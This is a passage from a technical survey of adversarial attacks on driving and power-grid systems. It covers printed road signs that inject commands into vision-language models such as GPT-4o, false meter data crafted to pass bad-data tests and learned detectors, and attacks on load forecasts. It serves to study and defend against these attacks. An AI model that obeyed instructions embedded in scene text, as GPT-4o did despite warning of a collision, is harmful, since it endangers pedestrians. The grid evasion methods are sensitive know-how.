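This perfect result applies to attacks the detector had already seen in training. Sahu and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector that learned only what normal images look like. It partly separated blurred images from normal ones but failed to separate the other two types of attacked images, so unfamiliar attacks may be much harder to detect.

Sahu and colleagues also state that their attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attacker would struggle to produce sound or radio waves precise enough to evade it. That is plausible for blur and interference, but ghost objects are digital changes, which an attacker with access to the images can control exactly. The researchers did not connect the detector to the car's controls, so a safe stop after an alarm remains a proposal.

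### When the model obeys a sign

A printed sign would probably pass a consistency check like AD²'s, because it is a real object that appears consistently across cameras and frames. Burbano and colleagues used such signs to give commands to a vision-language model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in material that the model was only meant to examine.

In the driving task, DriveLM chose actions for street scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving images. In one scene, the car waits while pedestrians cross, and the attacker uses a sign to try to make it drive on. The sign's wording was not always enough, since "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and worked in another.

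The attack therefore searches over words and appearance. A second language model generates short commands, then uses the results of testing them to generate more. An optimiser then tries combinations of these commands and sign colours, keeps the most successful and samples more like them. The attacker must be able to query the target model and know its written instructions, but needs no access to its internals. In a test of "proceed" commands on GPT-4o, plain black-and-white signs succeeded 66% of the time, and choosing the colours raised this to 84%.

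Across all target actions, the signs made GPT-4o choose the attacker's action in 81.8% of trials on the images used to design them. The table gives the results for new driving images and for a small robotic car. "Without sign" is how often the model chose that action when the sign was absent.

| Test | Model | Without sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driving images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
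| New driving images | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robotic car, sign beside route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside route | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The attack worked much better on GPT-4o than on InternVL, a smaller model with open weights. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read road signs could also make it easier for an attacker to command.

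For the robot test, the researchers placed a second robot in the way, printed the signs and photographed the scene through the first robot's camera. The percentages count the model's answers to those photographs, not collisions. The driving test also used still images. The paper's clearest closed-loop result comes from a simulated drone choosing between two roofs. It always chose the safer roof when there was no attack, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs when that roof carried a sign reading "Safe to land".

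Unlike a typical adversarial example, the sign is undisguised, and both the model and anyone nearby can read it. On the robot, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and warned of a possible collision, but still output a command to drive forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. The model wrongly treated part of the scene as an instruction. In the formula above, f_l takes both the image and the developer's instruction as input, and nothing in that structure guarantees that only the developer's instruction will be treated as a command. GPT-4o's answer also shows that a readable explanation works as a safety check only if the system acts on the warning in it.

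Cars cannot ignore all text, because they have to follow temporary signs and road workers' directions. They also cannot verify who put up each sign on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the circumstances. A human driver makes this judgment when a bystander holds up a "Proceed" sign while people are still crossing.

### How far this reaches cars in service

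None of the four studies tested a production car. UniAda and the flow-matching attack were tested on research models and require access to the car's digital images. Printed commands work without that access, so they are the more plausible threat on a public road.

Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models that had not been trained further for driving. They justify this by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow such models, but the source they cite describes PX4, an autopilot used mainly in drones. They leave the effect of driving-specific training to future work.

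Whether a false instruction on a sign can change how a car drives depends on what the car's vision-language model controls. If the model only describes the scene to passengers, the instruction cannot affect the driving. If the model chooses the manoeuvre, the outcome depends on what checks that choice. A separate LiDAR obstacle-detection system that can overrule the model could stop the car from driving into a pedestrian, but it might not prevent a wrong turn into an empty street.

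Most of the published sign attacks failed on the four production cars described earlier, so these success rates may not carry over to cars in service either. Features such as sign memory could raise or lower an attack's success rate against an end-to-end or vision-language model, so researchers would have to test the complete car.

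## False measurements, state estimation and learned detectors in power grids

Meter readings in a power grid have to be consistent with one another, and control rooms have checked for this consistency for decades to find faulty meters. An attacker who knows the grid well enough can falsify readings so that they pass this check. Researchers have therefore added machine-learning models trained to recognise the false data, but adversarial examples can fool those models too.

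### From meter readings to a state estimate

Engineers call each point where lines meet, such as a substation, a bus. The voltage at every bus alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and the phase angle measures how far one bus runs ahead of or behind another. In a simplified description known as the DC model, which treats all voltages as equal in size, the power flowing from bus i to bus j is

P_ij = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / X_ij.

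Here θ is the phase angle and X_ij is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. An operator who knows all the angles can calculate the flow on every line.

State estimation works in the other direction, from the flows to the angles. Let z be the list of m meter readings and x the list of n unknown angles. Then

z = Hx + e,

where e is measurement noise and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on each angle. H follows from the grid's layout, its reactances and the position of the meters. There are more readings than unknown angles, and because of the noise no set of angles fits all of the readings exactly. The software therefore chooses the estimate x̂ that minimises

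sum over i of (zᵢ − Hᵢx)² / σᵢ²,

where Hᵢ is row i of H and σᵢ is the typical error of meter i, so accurate meters count for more. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ².

A grid with three buses is small enough to work through by hand. Three lines connect the buses in a triangle, each with a reactance of 1, and each line has one meter of the same accuracy. Angles only matter relative to one another, so set θ₁ = 0. The readings should then be

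P12 = −θ₂, P13 = −θ₃, P23 = θ₂ − θ₃.

Suppose the meters read 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, in units of 100 megawatts. Bus 1 supplies 30 megawatts and bus 3 consumes them. The angles are θ₂ = −0.10 and θ₃ = −0.20. Two readings are enough to find both angles, and the third can be used to check them, because P12 + P23 must equal P13.

The full AC model also includes voltage magnitudes and reactive power, and replaces Hx with a nonlinear function h(x), so the software solves for x step by step. The same reasoning holds approximately for small changes, where H now describes how the readings respond near the current state.

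### The bad data test

The residual is the difference between the readings and the values that the estimated state implies:

r = z − Hx̂.

A broken meter usually makes it larger, because no set of angles can explain the faulty reading and the correct ones together. The bad data test raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. A common version computes

J = sum over i of rᵢ² / σᵢ².

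If the only measurement errors are Gaussian noise, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom and mean m − n. The operator sets the threshold so that noise alone rarely pushes J above it, for example 5% of the time. Other versions of the test use the length of r instead of J, as in the three-bus figures below.

If an attacker raises P13 alone by 0.06, P12 + P23 falls short of P13 by 0.06. The least-squares estimate spreads this mismatch evenly over the three lines, so each estimated flow differs from its reading by 0.02 and the residual is √(3 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.035. If the attacker instead raises both P13 and P23 by 0.06, P12 + P23 equals P13 and the residual is zero.

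| Readings | P12 | P13 | P23 | Residual | Estimated θ₂ | Estimated θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| P13 raised | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.035 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| P13 and P23 raised | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.26 |

These figures leave out measurement noise. If each meter has a typical error of 0.01, a threshold of about 0.02 gives false alarms 5% of the time. With that threshold, the test detects the change to P13 alone about 93% of the time. It raises an alarm for the coordinated change 5% of the time, the same rate as for unaltered readings, even though the estimate of θ₃ is off by 0.06.

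### False data that passes the test

The coordinated change is an example of a general method that Liu, Ning and Reiter published in 2009. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, restate the proof. The attacker chooses an error c for the state estimate and adds the false data

a = Hc

to the true readings. Because the estimate is a linear function of the readings, it changes by

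(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW · Hc = c.

The new residual is therefore

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old one. The false data look exactly like a real change in the state of the grid, so no threshold on the residual can separate the two. In the example, c lowers θ₃ by 0.06 and leaves θ₂ alone, which gives a = (0, 0.06, 0.06).

A false estimate is dangerous when an operator acts on it. According to the false readings, line 1–3 carries 26 megawatts and bus 3 consumes 42 instead of 30. If the line's limit were 25 megawatts, the operator might reduce generation or disconnect customers to relieve a nonexistent overload. An attacker could also lower both readings by 0.06. A line with a limit of 18 megawatts would then appear to carry 14 while actually carrying 20.

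The attacker needs to know H and control enough meters. As Li, Yang and colleagues explain, an attacker who controls any k readings can always construct such false data if k is greater than m − n. In the three-bus grid m − n = 1, so any two meters are enough. If the operator also metered the power entering or leaving each bus, the attacker would need five of the six readings. In a large grid, an attacker who chooses the meters well can need far fewer than m − n + 1, because shifting one angle only affects readings near that bus.

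Neither requirement is absolute. Later researchers showed how to attack with partial knowledge of H, or how to infer its structure from past measurements. To defend against these attacks, an operator can protect selected meters with encryption or install phasor measurement units, which measure angles directly using satellite time signals. A trustworthy direct measurement of θ₃ would expose the attack in the example. These upgrades cost money, whereas learned detectors run as software in the control room on data the operator already collects, which is part of their appeal.

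### Learned detectors

The usual learned detector is a neural network that takes the list of readings and labels it "normal" or "attacked". Researchers train it on examples of both. False data of the form a = Hc obey the physical equations but may still describe an unusual situation. If bus 3 has never consumed more than 33 megawatts at this time of day, a sudden rise to 42 is suspicious even though the flows add up.

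The evidence on these detectors comes from simulations on standard IEEE test grids, which have 14 to 118 buses in the studies discussed here. Researchers solve the power flow equations for many patterns of demand, add random noise to the results and treat them as meter readings. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, let demand at each bus vary independently between 80% and 120% of its normal value, and trained their basic detector on 5,000 normal and 5,000 falsified sets of readings. They argue that real demand data would give similar results, because the detector classifies each set of readings separately. They leave outliers, communication delays and tests on real, large grids to future work.

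Some false data may escape a learned detector without any adversarial perturbation. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied directions in which a large error in the state barely changes the readings. For instance, if lines 1–3 and 2–3 both had a reactance of 10, shifting θ₃ by 0.06 would change each flow by only 0.006, less than the meter noise in the example. A detector trained on larger attacks could easily treat such a change as noise. They propose a detector for such attacks that rescales the data without disturbing the physical relations between readings, and report that it outperforms several learned detectors on four test grids. They assume an attacker who can change any reading and has a large archive of normal data, which they describe as a worst case for testing detectors. They expect the attack to work less well for an attacker with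 fewer meters or poorer data.

### What an adversarial attack on the detector has to achieve

An attacker who expects a learned detector can add a perturbation d to the false data a, so that the control room receives z + a + d. The perturbation must make the detector output "normal", keep the residual below the threshold of the bad data test, and leave most of the intended error in the state estimate.

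Attack methods designed for images do not account for the residual. Suppose an attacker uses the fast gradient sign method on the three-bus grid to change each reading by 0.02, raising P12 and P23 and lowering P13. P12 + P23 then exceeds P13 by 0.06, and the residual rises to 0.035, the same as if the attacker had raised a single meter's reading by 0.06.

*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) is an August 2026 draft from a task force of the IEEE Power and Energy Society. It compares the fast gradient sign method on images with the same method on a learned detector of false grid data. On images, a stronger perturbation quickly raised the attack's success rate while the pictures still looked much the same. On the grid detector, the success rate stayed low while the residual grew steadily, and the residual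 crossed the alarm threshold before the attack succeeded often enough to be useful.

This is good news only against attackers who use the wrong tool. A better-informed attacker builds the physical equations into the search by restricting the perturbation to the form

d = H · d_c,

where d_c is a change to the state. The total false data are then H(c + d_c), which still have the form that leaves the residual unchanged. Chen and colleagues find d_c with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, minimising

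‖d_c‖ + λ · g(z + a + H · d_c).

Here g falls to zero once the detector outputs "normal", and λ is the weighting constant. The attacker also changes only the parts of the state that the original false data affected, so that the attack needs no additional meters. Under the AC model, H is only a local approximation, so the method relies on the perturbations being small.

Li, Yang and colleagues use a related method that calculates the gradient at each step, sets its entries for meters outside the attacker's control to zero, and projects the rest onto changes that satisfy the physical equations. The calculation has to keep up with new readings, which a traditional SCADA system collects every two to four seconds.

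The remaining difficulty is preserving the intended effect. Researchers measure this by the change of attack intensity,

CAI = ‖a + d‖ / ‖a‖,

which is 1 if the perturbation leaves the size of the false data unchanged. Suppose the detector for the three-bus grid accepts a load of up to 35 megawatts at bus 3, while the original false data imply 42. An attacker who only shifts θ₃ has to reduce the shift from 0.06 to 0.025, so the CAI is 0.42. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, existing studies generally show this trade-off, in which a higher success rate against the detector comes with a lower CAI. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the CAI fell as the original false data became larger.

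The measure is imperfect because it compares only sizes. If the perturbation reversed the sign of the false data, the CAI would be exactly 1, yet the operator would see a line as less loaded instead of more loaded. An attack with a low CAI may also still cause harm, since a smaller error may be enough if a line is already close to its limit.

### Why defences from image recognition fit poorly

One defence for image classifiers is a second model trained to tell adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. This defence assumes that the perturbation makes the input statistically unusual. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in power grids, because the perturbed readings have to obey the same physical equations as any others. In effect, they are more false data, chosen because the first detector misses them.

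Li, Yang and colleagues instead pad the input with random values, both in training and in use, so that an attacker cannot know exactly what the model will receive. In their simulations on the 118-bus grid, this greatly reduced the effect of adversarial attacks and only slightly reduced accuracy on other data. Chen and colleagues class the method among the static defences that a sophisticated attacker can get around, but they did not include it in their comparison.

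That comparison covered defensive distillation, gradient masking (hiding the gradient that an attacker would follow) and two forms of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. None of the four defenses detected any adversarial attacks on the 14-, 30- and 118-bus grids when an adaptive attacker kept probing the latest version of the model. The same models were about 90% to 99% accurate on ordinary readings and ordinary false data.

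Zografopoulos and colleagues consider this weakness against adaptive attackers especially serious in grids. A state estimator runs continuously for years, which gives an intruder time to observe the detector and the physical system before attacking.

### Moving target defence

In moving target defence, the operator changes the grid's electrical settings, detection models or communication network from time to time to make an attacker's knowledge of them outdated. An attack prepared for the old arrangement should then no longer fit.

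The physical version uses D-FACTS devices, which can alter a line's reactance and so change H to H′. The operator knows H′, so untampered readings still produce a small residual. The attacker's false data have the form Hc, and they change the residual unless some state error could produce them under H′.

Suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 2–3 in the example from 1 to 1.2. The readings now have to satisfy

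P12 + 1.2 · P23 = P13.

With the same 30 megawatts of demand at bus 3, the true flows become 0.094, 0.206 and 0.094, which satisfy this equation apart from rounding. The attacker, unaware of the change, again adds 0.06 to P13 and P23. The two sides now differ by 1.2 × 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.012, and the residual is

0.012 / √(1² + 1² + 1.2²) = 0.0065.

This is less than a fifth of the residual from raising P13 alone. With meter errors of 0.01, the bad data test would raise an alarm in about 10% of cases, compared with 5% for untampered readings. The reactance of line 2–3 would have to rise to about 2.8 to produce a residual of 0.035. A small change in one reactance may therefore do very little to help detection.

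Detection also depends on which lines the operator changes. If the operator altered only line 1–2, or altered lines 1–3 and 2–3 by the same factor, this attack would still leave no residual. Researchers have therefore developed methods for choosing where to install the devices and how to set them.

An attacker may also notice the defence. Testing the new flows against the old reactances gives a residual of 0.011, larger than the 0.0065 that the attack leaves for the operator. Noise hides both residuals in a single set of readings, but an attacker who is only reading measurements can average many sets before deciding whether to act. Researchers call a defence hidden if it is designed to keep attackers from detecting it.

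### A pool of changing detectors

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to the learned detector. They make ten copies of a trained network and randomly change each copy's weights by up to 10%. They retrain each copy on false data of a different typical size, and some copies also get adversarial training. The ten models decide by majority vote, and the operator periodically replaces all ten.

The pool relies on poor transfer, meaning that an attack that fools one model often fails against the others. If an attack fools each of the ten models 30% of the time, it fools six or more at once in about 5% of cases when the models err independently, and in 30% when they always err together. In the simulations, detection improved and transfer between the models fell as the pool grew. Adversarially training more of the models also helped, up to about six.

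The pool can also be combined with reactance changes. The table shows the share of adversarial attacks that each arrangement detected, the time needed to prepare the models and the increase in the cost of generating power. Changing reactances raises this cost because it moves the grid away from its cheapest operating point.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Preparation time | Extra generation cost |
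|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten models, six with adversarial training | 94.2% | 3,832 s | None |
| Large reactance change and the bad data test | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Large reactance change and one retrained model | Over 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Small reactance change and a pool of ten, one with adversarial training | Over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

If a grid spent 10 million dollars a day on generation, the large change would add 160,000 dollars a day and the small one 10,000. The small change was almost useless on its own, as in the three-bus example, because the ordinary bad data test still detected only 9%, 2% and 5% of the attacks on the three test grids. Most of the protection came from the models, because they had learned the new settings while the attack was still designed for the old ones.

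The costs exclude buying and maintaining the D-FACTS devices, which Chen and colleagues assume are already installed on 7 of the 20 lines in their 14-bus grid. A utility without these devices would pay much more than 0.1%.

The detection rates also depend on what the attacker knows. In these tests, the attacker knew the old reactances and the original network from which the pool was made, but not the new reactances or the models in the pool. The static defences had a detection rate of zero against an attacker who could study their current version, so part of the gap between the two results is due to secrecy. An attacker who had obtained the current pool and reactances might do much better.

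The defence therefore depends on how long the reactances stay secret. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that changing them every few hours is frequent enough to stay ahead of an attacker who has to infer them from measurements. Preparing the combined defence takes about 26 minutes, well within that interval. But the control room's software needs the new reactances to estimate the state, so an intruder with access to that software could read them.

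Zografopoulos and colleagues call moving target defence a promising approach against adaptive attackers, and the combined scheme they describe closely resembles this one. Two of the three people who developed this scheme, Yexiang Chen and Subhash Lakshminarayana, are also members of the task force, so the recommendation, though it may well be sound, does not independently confirm the results.

### False data that are too clean

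Another kind of attacker trains a neural network on past measurements and replaces the live readings with synthetic ones, without knowing H or starting from the true readings. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (October 2026), Liu, Wu and Liu tested three published attacks of this type. One network fills in all the readings from a few of them, another compresses and reconstructs a set of readings, and the third combines such a reconstruction with a generator trained to imitate real data.

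Detectors trained on the classical a = Hc attack often missed these synthetic attacks. One type of neural network had an F1 score of at least 0.99 on the classical attacks but zero on all three synthetic attacks, on both test grids. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The usual bad data test detected between 1% and 5% of attacks, which is about its false alarm rate.

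However, the synthetic readings had an obvious flaw, which was that they contained too little noise. The networks were trained to minimise the squared error between their output and real measurements, and a network trained this way tends to learn the average and lose the random scatter around it. For example, if a meter reads 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 when the true flow is 0.20, the single answer with the smallest squared error is 0.20. State estimation reveals the missing noise because it removes the part of the readings that the grid's state explains and leaves mostly noise.

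The usual test flags only residuals that are too large. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold, so the test also raises an alarm when J is unusually small. They set the two thresholds at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of normal data, which keeps the intended false alarm rate at 5%.

| Test grid | Median J, normal | Median J, three attacks | Detected by the usual test | Detected by the two-sided test |
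|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 40.2 | 1.9–10.0 | 1–5% | 89–93% |
| 118-bus | 354.7 | 8.0–16.0 | 2–5% | 99% |

In practice the two-sided test raised false alarms on about 4% of normal readings. It needs no examples of attacks and takes less than a microsecond once the state estimate is available. It works because having many spare readings makes J predictable. With 41 degrees of freedom, as in the 14-bus grid, J averages 41 and usually falls between about 32 and 50, so a J of 8 is abnormally low.

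The researchers also checked whether an attacker could stop training the network when its residuals looked normal. They found no such point in two training runs on the 14-bus grid. Early in training, the errors were so large that the upper threshold caught most of the attacks. Later, whenever the usual test detected 6% of attacks or fewer, the two-sided test detected at least 73%.

However, Liu and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the new test. The most direct adaptation would be to add random noise to the synthetic readings. The attacker would have to match the size of each meter's noise, but might be able to estimate it from past measurements. The two-sided test is a simple way to catch current synthetic attacks, but nobody has yet shown that it will catch attacks adapted to it.

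The two-sided test also has no special advantage against the classical attack, which adds Hc to the true readings. Those readings still contain their natural noise, so J is neither too large nor too small. Adversarial false data of the kind Chen and colleagues studied also keep this noise. Moving target defence and the two-sided test therefore address different attackers, and success against one kind is no evidence of protection against the other.

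Real meter noise may be less regular than simulated noise. When the researchers changed the noise in the 14-bus grid from Gaussian to other distributions, or correlated it between meters, the two-sided test detected 70% to 88% of one of the attacks, down from nearly 100%. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples each of normal and attacked residuals still detected about 99%, but with more false alarms (6% to 10%, depending on the noise). It also needs examples of the attack, which an operator may not have.

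### When the layout of the grid changes

Operators switch lines in and out of service for maintenance and after faults. Each change alters H and therefore the normal pattern of readings, so a detector trained on the old layout may then fail even without an attack. Moving target defence has the same side effect, which is why Chen and colleagues retrain their models after every change of reactance.

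In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, a companion to their paper on the two-sided test, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) examined whether using the residual could avoid the need for retraining. They trained detectors on one layout of a grid and tested them on others. On the 14-bus grid, a detector that used the raw readings had an average F1 score of 0.75 on its own layout and zero on the others. A small network that used only J scored 0.995 on its own layout and 0.994 on the others. Its average score on new layouts was above 0.98 on all four test grids, the largest of which had 118 buses.

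The reason lies in the number of spare readings. For honest readings, J averages ν = m − n whatever the layout. Suppose the random error in the synthetic readings has at most a share c of the normal noise variance, where c is now a number below 1, and that systematic errors add at most b to J. The attacked J then averages at most cν + b, so the gap between the two averages is at least

(1 − c)ν − b.

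This expression does not depend on which lines are in service, as long as ν stays the same. With ν = 41, c = 0.2 and b = 0, the attacked J would average at most 8.2. In the simulations it clustered around 8 on every layout of the 14-bus grid, although the researchers did not measure c and b directly. Using the whole list of residuals instead of J worked much less well, with F1 scores between 0.002 and 0.441 on new layouts, because the pattern of individual residuals changes when a line is switched.

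The attacks caused large errors in the estimated power flow even though the residuals were small. On the most affected line of the 14-bus grid, the median error was 4.9 megawatts, about 16% of the flow, compared with 0.3 megawatts in normal operation. In the worst 5% of cases, the error was at least 14.5 megawatts, or about half the flow.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the state estimator uses the correct current layout, so the method does not by itself protect against an attacker who also falsifies the reported position of a switch. The second is that the noise in different meters is independent. When Liu and colleagues made the noise correlated, the F1 score of the version that needs no attack examples fell from about 0.96 to 0.64 on every layout, including the one on which they had set its thresholds. Before relying on such a test, a utility could use its own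 records to check how strongly its meters' errors are correlated.

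## Learned forecasting, stability assessment and control in grids

Operators use state estimation to determine the current state of the grid. Researchers have also built learned models to forecast demand, predict whether the grid will remain stable after a fault, choose switching actions and detect intruders in network traffic. These models differ in who acts on their output and in which errors do the most harm.

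| Use | Input | Output | Who or what acts on it | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Past demand, weather, calendar | Demand or generation over the coming hours | Scheduling software and its operators | Demand forecast too low |
| Stability assessment | Voltages and power flows around a fault | "Stable" or "unstable" | Operators or automatic emergency controls | Unstable read as stable |
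| Grid control | Line flows, connections, generation | A switching action or generator setting | Grid equipment, directly or after approval | An action that overloads other lines |
| Intrusion detection | Network traffic, sometimes with measurements | An alarm, often with the type of attack | Security staff | An attack read as normal traffic |

### Demand forecasts and falsified temperatures

Electricity demand depends on the weather, so an attacker could distort a forecast by altering the weather data that utilities get from outside suppliers. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested such an attack on three neural networks trained on hourly demand in Switzerland. The attacker could change only the temperatures, each by at most 4°F (2.2°C).

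They made two black-box attacks. In one, the attacker trains a substitute model on past data and relies on transfer. In the other, the attacker queries the real model with one temperature raised slightly and then lowered slightly, and estimates the gradient for that input as

[f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)] / 2δ,

where δ is the small change. Repeating this for every temperature gives the direction in which to push each one. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand.

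| Network | Unaltered data | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute was trained on the same data as the target, which a real attacker would rarely have. The query attack doesn't need that data, but it does need access to the forecasting service.

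### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones will run, a step called unit commitment. They add a reserve in case the demand forecast is too low. Chen, Tan and Zhang set this reserve at 3% of forecast demand.

Suppose tomorrow's peak demand will be 9,000 megawatts. A forecast 1.6% too low gives 8,856 megawatts, and with a 3% reserve the operator schedules at least 9,122, which is enough. A forecast 12% too low gives 7,920 megawatts. With the same reserve, the operator schedules only 8,158 and may be 842 megawatts short. In general, a reserve equal to a fraction r of the forecast covers an underestimate of up to r / (1 + r) of actual demand, or 2.9% for a 3% reserve. The ordinary errors in the table average well below that limit, and the errors under attack average three to four times the limit.

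If the forecast is instead 12% too high, the operator prepares for 10,080 megawatts and wastes money running a power station that isn't needed.

Chen, Tan and Zhang simulated both cases with seven generators. Over ten weeks, attacks that lowered the forecast forced the simulated operator to disconnect customers on 27% of days when the attacker used the substitute model and 31% when it used queries. On 86% to 90% of days, the scheduled generators could not increase or reduce their output as fast as demand changed. On some days, attacks that raised the forecast added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. This appears to be the increase for the whole day, in which case it would be about a fifth of the daily cost.

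The simulated operator had fewer options than a real one, who can correct the forecast during the day, start fast gas turbines or import power. Chen, Tan and Zhang also give no failure rates for unaltered forecasts, so some of the ramping failures may come from the simplified set of generators rather than the altered forecasts. The forecast errors are therefore firmer evidence than the number of power cuts.

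Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) included the network in a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, and let the attacker choose which local forecasts to falsify. On the 118-bus test grid, a limited number of local attacks caused problems across the system.

### Restoring power after a blackout

Forecast errors may matter more after a blackout, when engineers reconnect customers in stages and have little spare generation. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a local network that splits into four microgrids, small sections that run on their own solar and battery supply. The forecasting model takes 72 hours of data as input, and the attack alters only the few weather values with the largest gradients.

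The restoration plan failed in three of the four microgrids, after changes to four, six and eight weather values. In the worst case, 81% of the demand stayed disconnected. The fourth microgrid had enough spare power to absorb the error.

Small errors caused these failures. In the worst-affected microgrid, the plan was based on a load of 2,822 kilowatts, but the true load was 2,844, or 0.8% higher. Good forecasts are often off by more than that without any attack. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is otherwise accurate, so the result mainly shows how little margin the simulated microgrids had. They recommend keeping more generation in reserve during the early stages, which would also help against ordinary forecast errors.

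### Price forecasts and weather models

A large forecast error doesn't always cause a large loss. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. Their white-box attacker tries to turn the forecast price curve upside down. If y is the forecast price in a given hour and μ the day's average, the attacker aims for

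μ − 3(y − μ).

If the average price is €80, an hour forecast at €40 would appear to cost €200 and an hour forecast at €120 would appear to cost −€40, so the factory would produce at the wrong time. The attacker also removes changes that would look absurd, such as solar power at night.

When Kortmann and Cramer kept the perturbations small enough to be hard to notice, the factories retained about 90% of their gains from flexible production. The direction of the perturbation mattered more than its size, because an error changes the schedule only if it changes which hours look cheapest. An attacker who designed the perturbation around the factory's schedule might do more damage. *Mind the Intention* (2026) mentions earlier attacks of this kind on grid scheduling, which were designed to raise costs rather than forecast errors.

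Kortmann and Cramer also summarise studies of solar and wind forecasts. In two of them, adversarial training made the forecasts more robust but less accurate, so a utility using it would get slightly worse forecasts even on days without an attack.

The weather forecast itself may come from a learned model. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google weather model. Changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, by amounts within normal noise, made it predict storms and heat waves that did not exist. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, detection rates stayed below 3.1%. The attack assumes white-box access, which is realistic because developers usually publish these models.

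The attacker would still need to corrupt data on the scale of one weather satellite. Imgrund and colleagues altered the combined weather map that GenCast receives rather than the raw satellite readings. In a real attack, the corrupted readings would have to remain effective after being merged with data from many sources. They did not test the effect on a power grid.

### Judging stability after a fault

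A short circuit lowers the voltage for a fraction of a second until protective equipment disconnects the faulty line. The voltage usually recovers, but electric motors slow down during the dip and then draw more current, which can hold the voltage down or cause it to collapse within seconds. Engineers can simulate this process in detail, but a learned classifier predicts the outcome much faster.

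Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier in *QSTAformer*. It uses 0.09 seconds of voltage and power measurements to label the situation "stable" or "unstable". In their design, an "unstable" label immediately triggers emergency measures. One layer of the network uses a quantum circuit, which the researchers simulated on an ordinary computer.

If the model classifies a stable grid as unstable, the emergency measures may disconnect some customers unnecessarily. Classifying an unstable grid as stable is much more serious, because the measures don't start during the few seconds in which they could prevent a wider collapse.

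Overall accuracy does not show this difference. If 20 of 1,000 faults lead to instability, a model that labels every case stable is 98% accurate but misses all 20 unstable ones. Utilities therefore need to know the miss rate, the share of unstable cases that the model labels stable.

Li, Ma and colleagues tested white-box and grey-box attacks on the voltage readings. They left out black-box attacks because they expect a utility to notice the many queries these need. They describe their perturbations of 1%, 3% and 5% of normal voltage as within the error that the standard for these instruments allows. But the standard's usual limit in steady conditions is 1%, so the 3% and 5% perturbations would be easier to notice.

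Without an attack, the model was about 99.9% accurate. Under the strongest gradient attacks, its accuracy collapsed completely, falling below what random guessing between the two options would achieve. After adversarial training, its accuracy under attack averaged 95.4%.

This figure does not give the miss rate, which matters because an attacker who wanted to cause a collapse would aim for missed instabilities. About 48% of the samples were unstable. If the test set had the same share, the model would miss about 9% of unstable cases if every error were a missed instability, and none if every error were a false alarm.

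The test of the defence was also mild. According to the paper, the researchers made the adversarial examples first and then divided them between training and testing, so they tested the retrained model on more examples of a kind it had already seen, not on a new attack designed against it. Many of the labels are also uncertain, because in 1,150 of the 2,040 simulated cases it was unclear whether the grid was stable, and a clustering algorithm assigned the label. Accuracy on those cases measures agreement with the algorithm.

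### Agents that switch power lines

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in a simulated grid and receives a reward for keeping the grid running cheaply. The agent takes as input the power flow on each line and how the lines are connected, then changes those connections or a generator's output.

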